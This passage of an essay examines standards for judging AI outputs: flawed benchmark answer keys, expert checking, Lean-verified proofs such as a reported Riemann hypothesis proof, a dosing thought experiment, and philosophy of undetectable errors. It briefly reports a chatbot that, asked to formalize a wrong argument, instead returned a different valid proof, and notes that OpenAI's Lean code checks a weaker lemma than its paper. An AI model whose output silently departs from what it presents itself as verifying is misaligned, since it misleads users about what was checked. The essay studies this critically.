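Ríos points to another, the rule that a question was kept only if the AI models got it wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. The models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly, so the organizers discard 855 of them and keep 95. But nearly all of the 50 faulty questions survive, because a model that gives the true answer to one of them is marked wrong. The finished exam has about 145 questions, and the share with a wrong official answer has risen from 5% to about a third.

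The exam's makers reported an error rate of 18% from their own check, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum discussion of the audit. A later project, *HLE-Verified* (2026), had outside specialists assess each question, its answer and its explanation. It also compared the answer key with answers from AI models, and internal reviewers then made the decision. The project kept 668 questions unchanged and sent the rest for repair or to a pool of uncertain items. The reviewers were deliberately cautious, so a question left out of the 668 didn't necessarily have a wrong answer.

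FutureHouse based its corrections on published research. Experts write that research too, but it can report experiments whose results contradict what they expected. To find out whether 18% or 30% is closer to the truth, we have to examine the disputed questions and the evidence for each answer, rather than count the specialists on each side.

### Specialists and planted errors

The audits so far compared one expert judgment with another. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether specialists could check the claims in long research reports that AI agents write from many sources, and they found a way to know the right answer in advance.

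The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in their fields, which included public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, AI systems produced reports on them, and the student chose the three they felt most confident checking. The researchers sampled about 40 claims from each report and mixed in others whose answers they already knew. Most of these planted claims were real sentences the researchers had altered, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The rest were narrow claims they had confirmed in the cited source. A quarter of the items were planted, and the students knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

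Specialists working alone judged 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Of the 143 planted claims in the test set, 120 were false, so rejecting them all would have scored 84%, assuming that any form of rejection counted. The score mostly reflects how often specialists failed to reject a false claim, and it might well have been higher with a more typical mixture of true and false claims. It is still a poor result for people checking reports on their own subjects.

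The students then acted as auditors. They saw an AI fact-checker's verdict and reasons, and changed their own answer if the fact-checker had better evidence. Their accuracy rose to about 80% after the first round and 90.9% after the third, as the researchers brought in stronger fact-checkers. In the first round, the students correctly changed their minds on 22.4% of the planted claims, while a mistaken fact-checker misled them on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the student and the fact-checker were both wrong, so comparing their answers didn't reveal the mistake.

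The researchers ultimately judged the planted claims by their own record of what they had changed, so they could say a specialist was wrong even when the fact-checker agreed with the specialist. They had no such record for the ordinary claims and relied on published sources, so a claim that repeats a mistake found throughout the literature would count as supported.

### The case for consensus

Experts' answer keys can be badly wrong, but so far the alternatives have been hard to use. The hospital would have to wait a year to count deaths, and nobody can build HCH or assemble Firth's observers. A panel of specialists is available now, and it can work publicly, so that patients can find out who served on it, what they read and why they decided as they did. The AI's developer then can't quietly substitute its own standard, and anyone with better evidence can point out the panel's mistakes.

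Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the DeepFact study by the group that ran it, argues for auditing a key in this way whenever an AI disagrees with it, and correcting the key before scoring the AI. Revision can also be fairly quick. In the study, the first round of checking took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three rounds of auditing together took the rest.

The process only catches mistakes that somebody disagrees with, though. Huang and colleagues also ran their fact-checker on an older set of scientific claims, where it matched the answer key 84.6% of the time. They reviewed the disagreements, found that many were due to problems with the key, and raised their estimate of the fact-checker's accuracy to 94.7%. But they examined only the cases where the fact-checker and the key differed, so the estimate could only go up, and any mistake the two shared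 would have gone unnoticed.

The best thing about expert consensus is that it is open to revision, but this also counts against treating consensus as the standard itself. When specialists revise an answer, they think they are correcting it. If the earlier consensus had made the earlier answer right, there would have been nothing to correct, and the new evidence would only have changed what specialists agreed on. A defender of consensus could follow the philosopher Charles Peirce and define the right answer as the one investigators would agree on if they kept investigating for long enough. That is a respectable view, but it relies on the judgment of an imaginary future profession, so it is a form of idealized judgment. It also gives up the main advantage of an expert panel, which is that the board can get an answer this week.

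### The verdict on the hospital's doses

The hospital's clinicians approve every dose. Suppose the board also consults eleven outside specialists, who have read the same research, know of no danger, and approve the doses too. If expert consensus is the standard, the doses pass, and the thirty deaths don't affect the verdict. Under *Bolam* a court would probably clear the clinicians of negligence, and *Bolitho* would make little difference, because their reasoning is sound given what they know.

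"The specialists of the day" could mean specialists at the time the dose is given or at the time it is judged. Suppose a study in 2030 revealed the danger, much as a clinical trial once showed that widely prescribed heart-rhythm drugs were killing patients. Specialists in 2030 would then count this year's doses as failures, although today's specialists would pass them. In the hospital case, nobody ever discovers the danger, so the doses pass on either reading.

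If consensus is only evidence, a dose that every specialist approved can still be a failure, and their approval may not make failure any less likely. Suppose thirty of the 10,000 doses each kill a patient, and nothing on the charts distinguishes those doses from the others. A specialist might then approve 99% of the safe doses and 99% of the deadly ones. A dose picked at random has a 0.3% chance of being deadly before review, and the same chance after one specialist, or a hundred, have approved it.

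## Judging an output by a formal specification

A machine can check an output against a formal specification, regardless of what current experts think of the output. This standard works best in mathematics, where people can now accept machine-checked proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. For many fuzzy tasks, nobody knows how to write a formal specification.

### How Lean checks a proof

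The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes mathematicians' usual experience of thinking a proof is complete, then finding a tiny error that invalidates it. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs. Microsoft developed one, Lean, in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

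Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first needs a *definition*: a whole number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The *statement* is that for all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, so is a + b. For the proof, she takes the k for which a = k + k and the l for which b = l + l, and offers k + l as the number that gives a + b when added to itself. She then has to show that (k + k) + (l + l) = (k + l) + (k + l), which follows from facts about addition that others have already proved in Lean.

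A part of Lean called the *kernel* then checks that every step of the finished proof follows by a permitted rule. The steps ultimately rest on definitions and on *axioms*, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. A user can cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or by writing "sorry" where a step is missing, but Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on, and both tricks appear in that list.

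In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) emphasizes that the kernel is small and that users can export a proof and have other programs check it. People have to trust the kernel, and a small program is easier to get right.

The kernel doesn't compare the statement with what its author meant. If a careless definition of "even" allowed k to be a fraction, 3 would be even, because 3 = 1½ + 1½. The kernel would accept a proof that 3 is even, and the proof would be valid under that definition.

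### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call its trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He wrote in a four-page note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, 2026). The proof exists only as Lean code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it all, without checking anything. Alpöge acknowledged that the proof uses methods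 outside his field that he doesn't fully understand.

The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, issued a joint statement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces it in full. The two groups certified that both the statement and the proof are correct, on the basis of four criteria:

- The statement is right. It is Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
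- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and produced the same export file, which contains the raw proof.
- The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found an exact match.
- The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, some of them in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

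The third criterion is necessary because a library of this size could contain a theorem with the right name but an easier statement. Matching the theorem to Mathlib also rules out a definition that somebody adjusted to suit the proof, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's definition is:

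For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The condition s ≠ 1 doesn't appear in most textbooks. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the definition excludes that point. A number theorist can read the whole definition in a minute and see that the extra condition does no harm. She must still trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which is also short enough for people to examine.

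### Could all the checkers be wrong?

Lean has had bugs, and one might cause it to accept a flawed proof of this length. Using several checkers reduces that risk, as long as they don't share the bug. Panels of experts also need to avoid shared errors, but this is easier with checkers because programmers can write a new one from scratch in another language. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two other checkers, nanoda (written in Rust) and con-leche, accepted the full proof.

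Separate programs could still share a flaw in the logic they all implement. The joint statement addresses this by citing con-leche and a further checker, con-ron. Both come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. All these programs checked an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered.

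Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export file. By 22 November, the official kernel had accepted every file separately, but two longer checks with it were still running.

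The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. That seems right, but the proof could also be of the wrong theorem if Mathlib's definition contained a mistake that every expert had missed. This is hard to believe, because the definition is short and the problem is famous.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk.

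By the formal specification, the theorem passes now.

### A wrong argument with a correct translation

Alpöge released only code, so the code was the whole output. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which it announced on 8 September 2026, consisted of a 166-page paper written by its model and a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI said that the model had found a case in which a solution breaks down after a finite time.

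In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argued that the Lean version can't vouch for the paper. They begin with a school-level example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gives a chatbot this proof: the roots of p are −1, which counts twice, and 1, which counts once, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative.

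The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong. At x = 0, p(x) is 1, while (x − 1)(x + 1)² is −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is less than 1. In fact the root that counts twice is 1, so the correct factorization is

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1, which proves the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof. The chatbot instead returned a correct proof that used the right factorization, and Lean accepted it. A user who took that as confirmation of her own argument would be mistaken.

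The usual way of making these translations explains the result. An AI starts with a correct formal statement of the theorem and a written argument, then writes a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean never compares the proof with the written argument. If the argument is wrong, a faithful translation will never pass, so the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

### Four derivatives and five

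Bastounis and colleagues found a real mismatch in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper, one of the smaller results that lead to the theorem. The lemma concerns functions that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. An operation N takes the rate of change of such a function in one fixed direction. The reverse operation takes a function F and gives the function N⁻¹F whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large and how rough N⁻¹F can be.

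Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For every whole number m from 0 upwards, the two versions claim:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants Cₘ and Kₘ don't depend on F. The paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, and the Lean code needs m + 5.

The difference comes from how each version adds up waves. Any such F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers and has size |k|. If we control m + 4 derivatives of F, each wave's height is at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). Reversing N can multiply the height by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|^m, which leaves at most about 1/|k|³. The number of waves with frequencies of size close to r is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r², which is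 finite. The Lean code arranges the calculation to leave 1/|k|⁴ instead. That sum is also finite, but the extra power of |k| requires one more derivative of F.

Lean therefore checked a weaker lemma than the one in the paper. For a wave that repeats 100 times across the pattern, the fifth derivative is about 628 times as large as the fourth, so, ignoring constants, the Lean version allows N⁻¹F to be that much larger. This may not matter for the final theorem, because the weaker lemma may still be strong enough to prove it, and F is smooth, so its fifth derivative always exists.

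The team also found that the paper and the Lean code give different bounds on the effect of pressure and prove them differently. The paper cites a published result for one step, while the Lean code uses a method that doesn't need it. Finding the discrepancy took two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

### Which output failed?

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. "Nor do we say that it is correct," Hansen added, as quoted in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error* (Reed, 2026). *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. It also gives OpenAI's response that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI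 has confirmed the discrepancy.

If we ask simply whether OpenAI's output was a failure, we run three questions together:

| What we judge | The polynomial example | Navier–Stokes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The theorem | Passes | Passes, if the formal statement is right |
| The written argument | Fails | Lean can't settle it |
| The code as a translation of the argument | Fails | Fails in at least two places |

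OpenAI described its code as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. That description may well be accurate if "results" means the final theorems, but not if it includes every lemma. A mathematician can rely on the code if she only wants to know whether solutions can break down, but if she uses the four-derivative bound in her own work, she is relying on a claim in the paper that the code she saw doesn't check.

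Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could compare the argument with the code for every text. Their reason is that working out what an ambiguous mathematical text means can be harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in general. This result is about the worst cases, so it doesn't prevent people from comparing one lemma with one piece of code, as the team did.

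Better tools could make it easier to compare the code with the written proof. Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, presents a proof checker that reports which definitions it had to look up at each step. If the report lists a definition that the written proof never uses, the code may follow a different argument. Coquand cautions that a matching report doesn't prove that the arguments are the same.

### Chess positions with known answers

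Chess has specifications for individual moves. An *endgame tablebase* covers every position with a small number of pieces and gives the result if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build one by working backwards from the positions in which the player to move is in checkmate, which they mark as lost. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and it is lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program applies these two rules until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Tablebases now cover all of the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

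These tables have shown that experts were wrong about some endgames. Since the nineteenth century, chess writers had believed that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain defensive position. In 1983 a tablebase by the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that the bishops can break it down, although winning this endgame can take up to 66 moves.

In one seven-piece chess position, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and a grandmaster couldn't explain why most of these moves are better than the alternatives. If an engine without access to the tablebase plays a move that turns the win into a draw, the tablebase shows that the move was an error, even though no grandmaster could have told by looking at the board. A tablebase can judge a single move, while matches between engines show which is stronger overall but never expose a weakness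 that both engines share.

Even for chess endgames, someone has to choose the specification. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tablebases ignore this rule, so they list as wins some positions in which the opponent could claim a draw before losing. Whether an engine makes an error by giving up such a "win" depends on which table is used to judge it. A table of results also treats all drawing moves as equally good, while a player facing a human opponent would prefer one that sets a trap.

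### From the output to the specification

People can accept a 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without judging the code themselves, as long as someone has checked Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. Humans then judge the specification instead of the output, which is a great improvement when the specification is short and the output is long. They can also agree on the specification before they see any output, so an AI can't influence them with a persuasive but false proof. But they can still get the specification wrong, as experts do when they write answer keys for benchmarks.

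A specification can leave out something that everyone wants. De Moura describes an AI that converted zlib, a program for compressing files, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. If the only requirement were that decompressing a compressed file must give back the original, a program that left every file unchanged would meet it and save no space. We notice this gap immediately because we know what compression is for, but a similar gap could be much harder to find in a specification with a thousand requirements.

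The same difficulty can lead to a dispute about whether someone has solved a problem at all. Yang–Mills theory underlies much of particle physics, and Clay offers another prize for proving that the theory exists mathematically and has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence, which it described as part of the prize problem, and a committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, one hostile critic's blog post, argues that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless further work establishes properties such as the mass gap. Both sides can agree that the code is valid and still disagree about whether it proves what Clay asked for, and running the checkers again won't settle that disagreement.

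Mathematicians may also want more from a proof than a true theorem. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require new mathematics. ENTER.CO quotes another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who considers Alpöge's proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says that no human understands it yet. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano says of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". An output can prove the required theorem and still disappoint people who hoped to learn from it, and nobody has written that hope down in a form that a machine can check.

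### The verdict on the hospital's doses

Suppose the hospital writes a protocol for one of its drugs. It uses *clearance*, a measure of how much blood the kidneys clean in a minute:

- The dose must be at most 0.8 mg per kilogram of body weight.
- The dose must never exceed 50 mg.
- If the patient's clearance is below 30 ml a minute, the dose must be at most 20 mg.

A machine can easily check whether a dose meets these requirements. The hospital could even have its dosing program rewritten in Lean, with a proof that it follows the protocol for every patient.

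One patient weighs 60 kg and has a clearance of 38 ml a minute, and the AI gives her 40 mg. The limit for her weight is 0.8 × 60 = 48 mg, and her clearance isn't below 30, so the dose passes. But suppose the drug builds up to dangerous levels in anyone whose clearance is below 45. The dose would then kill her but still be correct under the protocol. Even if the other twenty-nine patients died in the same way, all 10,000 doses would still pass.

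A good dose can also fail the protocol. Another patient might survive only on 55 mg, a dose that breaks the second rule. The proof applies to the numbers in the hospital's records, so if an entry is wrong, the program can calculate an overdose and still comply with the protocol.

The hospital could add the requirement that no dose may cause a death, which is much closer to what everyone wants. But a machine can't check that from a patient's chart. It could check the dose against a mathematical model of how the drug behaves in the body, and prove that the patient in the model survives. Somebody would then have to judge whether the model matches real patients. If the people who built the model also mistakenly believe that the danger begins at 30, the machine can approve a dose that kills a real patient.

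In mathematics, a formal statement can express exactly what people want to know, so meeting it can be the standard for success. The hospital's protocol is a set of rules that people hope will keep patients alive, so meeting it is better understood as a test of whether an output succeeds. If someone discovered the danger, the hospital could change the threshold from 30 to 45, and the same 40 mg dose would then fail. But nobody connects the deaths to the doses, so the threshold stays at 30.

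## The argument that undetectable errors are harmless

Nobody at the hospital ever finds out that the protocol's threshold is wrong, so a skeptic might ask why the doses count as a failure. The skeptic could argue that an error no patient, doctor or auditor will ever know about makes no difference, isn't real, harms nobody, or would have come to light if it mattered. These four arguments need separate replies.

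It helps to separate three things that people can mean by an undetected error:

- The error has no effects. The AI calculates 41 mg when the right dose is 40 mg, but the pump delivers only multiples of 5 mg, so the patient gets 40 mg either way.
- The error has effects that nobody notices. A dose that is slightly too high costs a patient a little of her kidney function, which nobody measures.
- The error has effects that people notice but blame on something else. A dose kills a patient, and her doctor writes "heart failure" on the death certificate.

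The skeptic is right that an error with no effects does no harm. But the thirty deaths at the hospital, like the one on the death certificate, are effects that doctors and families notice and blame on the patient's illness.

### Faults that never reach the result

Computer hardware provides good evidence that many errors have no effects. Neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from a chip's own packaging sometimes flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. *Architectural Vulnerability Analysis*, a textbook chapter, defines the *architectural vulnerability factor* as the fraction of these faults that cause errors the user can see. In a component with a factor of 28%, about 28 of every 100 such faults will cause visible errors.

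The factor depends on what the component does. A branch predictor guesses which instructions a program will need next. If a flipped bit makes it guess wrongly, the processor discards the work and takes the right path, so the factor is 0%. The program counter tracks which instruction comes next. A flipped bit there makes the processor run the wrong instructions, so the factor is close to 100%.

Most components fall in between, and engineers can estimate the factor by working out how often each storage cell holds a bit that the final result depends on. In simulations of a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2, the cells of the instruction queue, where instructions wait to run, held such a bit 28% of the time on average. They were idle 30% of the time, and for the other 42% they held something the result didn't need, such as an instruction that does nothing or a calculation whose answer the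 program never uses. The factor for the execution units, which do the calculating, was 9%. The engineers treated every bit as necessary unless they could show that it wasn't, so these figures are upper limits, and on average at least 72% of faults in the instruction queue don't affect the program's result.

This matters because protecting against faults makes chips slower, larger and more expensive. A designer who tried to prevent every fault would waste much of the effort.

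However, the engineers judged a fault harmless by working out what the program would do with the bit, not by checking whether anyone had noticed it. They call faults that change a program's output without warning *silent data corruption*. If a designer adds a circuit that detects these faults, users start to see error messages about faults that were already there.

Whether a fault has an effect also depends on what counts as one. A programmer who inspects a program's variables may see a wrong value that would never have reached the normal output. A fault in a processor's branch predictor leaves the result unchanged but makes the program slightly slower, which may matter to someone who needs the answer quickly.

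### A difference that makes no practical difference

The skeptic's first argument comes from the American pragmatists. Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), proposed a rule for working out what an idea means. Under this rule, our whole idea of a thing is our idea of the practical effects it could conceivably have. To say that something is heavy, for example, is to say that it will fall if nothing holds it up.

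William James, in *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), settled disputes using the rule that "there can be no difference anywhere that doesn't make a difference elsewhere." He reports the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's complaint about a long quarrel over the inner structure of certain compounds, in which neither theory predicted any experimental result that the other didn't. Ostwald compared it to an argument about whether a brownie or an elf makes bread rise.

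Suppose two AI systems prescribe different doses, but for any patient the doses would lead to exactly the same recoveries, side effects and deaths. If a critic insists that one system's doses are still wrong, the skeptic can fairly ask what that means, and it is hard to see how the critic could answer. The skeptic then argues that it is equally meaningless to call something an error if nobody can detect it, because it doesn't change what anybody does.

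But the pragmatists' rule is about effects, and an error can have effects that nobody traces to it. James asks for a difference in concrete fact, "imposed on somebody, somehow, somewhere and somewhen". At the hospital, thirty people a year die who would otherwise have lived, which is a concrete difference even though nobody knows what caused it.

Peirce rejected the idea that an error stops being one if nobody ever corrects it. He defined truth as what investigators would agree on if they carried their investigation far enough, however long that took. Human stubbornness might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts, he wrote, but that wouldn't make it the claim that proper investigation would have reached. He also considered the objection that some facts, such as the contents of lost books, are gone for good. He replied that we can't know which questions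 are hopeless, since a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

Peirce's rule has more trouble with errors that are never triggered. In 1878 he imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. He thought it wouldn't be false to call that diamond soft, because the question was only about how we choose to arrange our words. Similarly, suppose a dosing program would give a fatal dose to anyone who weighs more than 300 kg, but no such patient ever comes to the hospital. On Peirce's early view, whether the program is faulty is also only a question about words.

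By 1905 Peirce had changed his mind and held that the diamond really was hard, because it would have resisted pressure if something had pressed on it. This seems a better view of the program too. An engineer who finds the fault has learned something about what the program would do, and she has a good reason to fix it, because she can't rule out that a patient over 300 kg will arrive someday. Peirce allowed for a similar possibility even in 1878, when he wrote that a stone at the bottom of the ocean "may be fished up tomorrow".

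### A truth that nobody could verify

The British philosopher Michael Dummett gives the skeptic a deeper argument. He held that we learn what a sentence means by learning what would show it to be true. A child learns "it's raining" from occasions when people can see or feel the rain, and later shows that she understands the sentence by using it on the right occasions. But nobody could teach her what it would be for a sentence to be true if no one could ever find out, and nothing she did could show that she understood this. Dummett concluded that we have no conception of truths that could never be verified, a view known as *antirealism*. If he is right and no possible investigation could show that an output fails, then it isn't true that the output fails.

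An antirealist of this kind seems committed to the principle that every truth could be known. In symbols, for every statement p,

p → ◊Kp,

where Kp means that somebody knows p at some time, and ◊ means "it is possible that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets out a short proof that this principle leads to an absurd conclusion. We can follow the proof with one of the hospital's doses. Let p be "dose 4,117 killed the patient", and suppose that this is true and that nobody ever knows it.

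1. The dose killed the patient and nobody ever knows that it did: p ∧ ¬Kp.
2. If every truth could be known, somebody could know this whole statement: ◊K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
3. Anyone who knew the whole statement would know both halves. She would know that the dose killed the patient, and she would know that nobody ever knows this.
4. People can know only what is true, so it would follow that nobody ever knows that the dose killed the patient. But she knows it, which is a contradiction.
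5. So nobody could possibly know the statement in step 1, even though it is true.

Anyone who still holds that every truth could be known has to deny step 1, for this dose and for every other example. Every truth would then be known by someone at some time, which hardly anyone believes. Nobody can know the combination, that the dose killed her *and* nobody ever knows it. The proof doesn't imply that the cause of death itself is unknowable, since a blood test might have revealed it. Every failure that stays unrecognized forever provides another example of such an unknowable combination.

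The logician Frederic Fitch published the proof in 1963, though an anonymous referee had sent him a version of it in 1945. In 2005 researchers discovered that the referee was Alonzo Church. Fitch wanted to protect a theory of value similar to Railton's, not to refute antirealism. On that theory, something is valuable to a person if knowing some truth would make her want it. Unknowable truths cause trouble for the theory, so Fitch limited it to knowable ones.

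Antirealists have several replies. One, which Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982, is that the final step relies on classical logic. Intuitionistic logic, which Dummett favoured on other grounds, doesn't allow us to go from "it is not the case that p is false" to "p is true". In this logic, the proof shows that there are no unknown truths, but not that every truth is known. An antirealist can consistently accept the first claim and deny the second.

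Even with this reply, intuitionistic logic lets us conclude that if nobody ever knows that the dose killed the patient, then it didn't. That might be tolerable in mathematics, for someone who thinks that mathematical truth depends on proof, but it is very hard to believe about a death. By the same reasoning, if nobody ever knows that the dose *didn't* kill her, then it is false that it didn't. If nobody ever knows either way, the two conclusions contradict each other. The antirealist therefore has to deny that there are any questions that nobody ever settles, and can say only that not every question gets settled. Some defenders accept these consequences as part of tying truth to knowledge.

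Dummett himself proposed a different repair in 2001. He applied the principle only to basic statements and defined the truth of compound statements in terms of their parts. Because "p and nobody ever knows p" is compound, the proof fails at its first step. Neil Tennant's restriction is milder and excludes only statements that nobody could know without contradiction. Critics object that the only reason for such restrictions is to avoid the paradox. Williamson has also constructed a version of the paradox that he thinks gets around Tennant's restriction, but Tennant disputes that it does.

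Dorothy Edgington suggested in 1985 that people in one possible situation might know what nobody knows in another. Suppose the hospital had hired an auditor who traced the death to dose 4,117. She could know that the dose was fatal, and perhaps that nobody finds out in a situation without her, such as the actual one. Williamson objects that it's unclear how someone in a merely possible situation could think about our situation rather than one of the countless others that resemble it.

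The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on where the proof goes wrong, if it does. Tennant points out that the proof at most shows that some truths are unknowable for purely logical reasons. It doesn't show that any ordinary facts about drugs or diamonds are impossible to discover, so it doesn't refute every form of antirealism.

But the forms of antirealism that survive don't help the skeptic much. With Dummett's restriction or Edgington's distinction, "dose 4,117 killed the patient" can be true if somebody *could* have found out, even if nobody did. Only the intuitionistic reply makes the claim false if nobody ever knows it, which is the least believable part of that reply. Most unrecognizable failures would still count as failures, because a better instrument might reveal what the people and instruments now available can't. Antirealism would rule out only failures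 that no possible investigation could reveal.

### What nobody experiences

A skeptic might argue that an undetected error is real but harms nobody. A harm has to make somebody's life go worse, and it's plausible that a life can go well or badly only through what the person living it experiences. Philosophers call this the *experience requirement*. If someone writes an insulting letter about you and burns it before anyone reads it, your life seems to go as well as before. Epicurus applied similar reasoning to death, which he thought could not harm us because we no longer exist to experience anything.

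An overdose that kills a patient in her sleep causes no unpleasant experience, but few people would call it harmless, so the requirement can't mean that every harm has to feel bad. Its defenders can instead compare the experiences she has with those she would otherwise have had. If she dies at 62 and would have lived happily to 75, she loses thirteen years of good experiences.

This kind of comparison leads to the *counterfactual account of harm*, on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Thomas Nagel's "Death" (1970) similarly argues that death is bad because it takes the good things in life from us. Nagel imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, but it is a terrible misfortune for him because of the life he could have had.

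Under the counterfactual account, the deaths at the hospital and many lesser effects of a wrong dose are harms even if only experiences matter. A patient nauseated by a wrong dose feels just as sick if she blames the hospital food. She experiences the effect without recognizing the error, so undetected errors can be harmful even if the experience requirement is correct.

The requirement matters more when an error leaves everyone's experiences as they were. Suppose an AI translates a poet's only book badly. Foreign readers admire the translation and write her warm letters about it, and neither she nor they ever learn how far it departs from her poems. By the experience requirement, nothing bad has happened to her, but many people would disagree. Nagel discusses a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. He thinks the natural view is that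 discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is already bad.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known thought experiment on this question. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. You might seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and while inside you wouldn't know that none of it was real. If experience were all that mattered, you would have every reason to plug in for life. Nozick expects most people to refuse, because they want to *do* things and to be a certain sort of person.

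The refusals may partly reflect attachment to the life people already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine instead that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it. About half of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's example as evidence, though those who would leave still seem to want something besides good experiences.

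We can say that the poet's translator failed without settling this question. The translation doesn't mean what she wrote, so it fails as a translation whether or not it harmed her. If we judge it only by its consequences, we have to decide whether to count a loss she never feels.

The counterfactual account has problems of its own. Suppose the AI gives a patient a fatal dose at noon, but if it hadn't, a clinician would have given her the same dose a minute later. She is hardly worse off than she would have been, so the account implies that the AI did her almost no harm, although its dose killed her. The account can also imply harm where there seems to be none. If the hospital plans to give every patient a free holiday and then decides not to, the patients are worse off than they would have been, but most people wouldn't say that the hospital had harmed them. These are good reasons to refine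 the definition, but they don't help the skeptic, because neither problem depends on whether anyone finds out.

### Errors that matter get fixed

A more practical skeptic can accept that hidden errors may be real and harmful but doubt that they do much damage for long. The argument is that when an AI makes serious mistakes, something visibly goes wrong, people complain, and the developers retrain it. The only errors that last are those too small to notice, and small errors do little harm.

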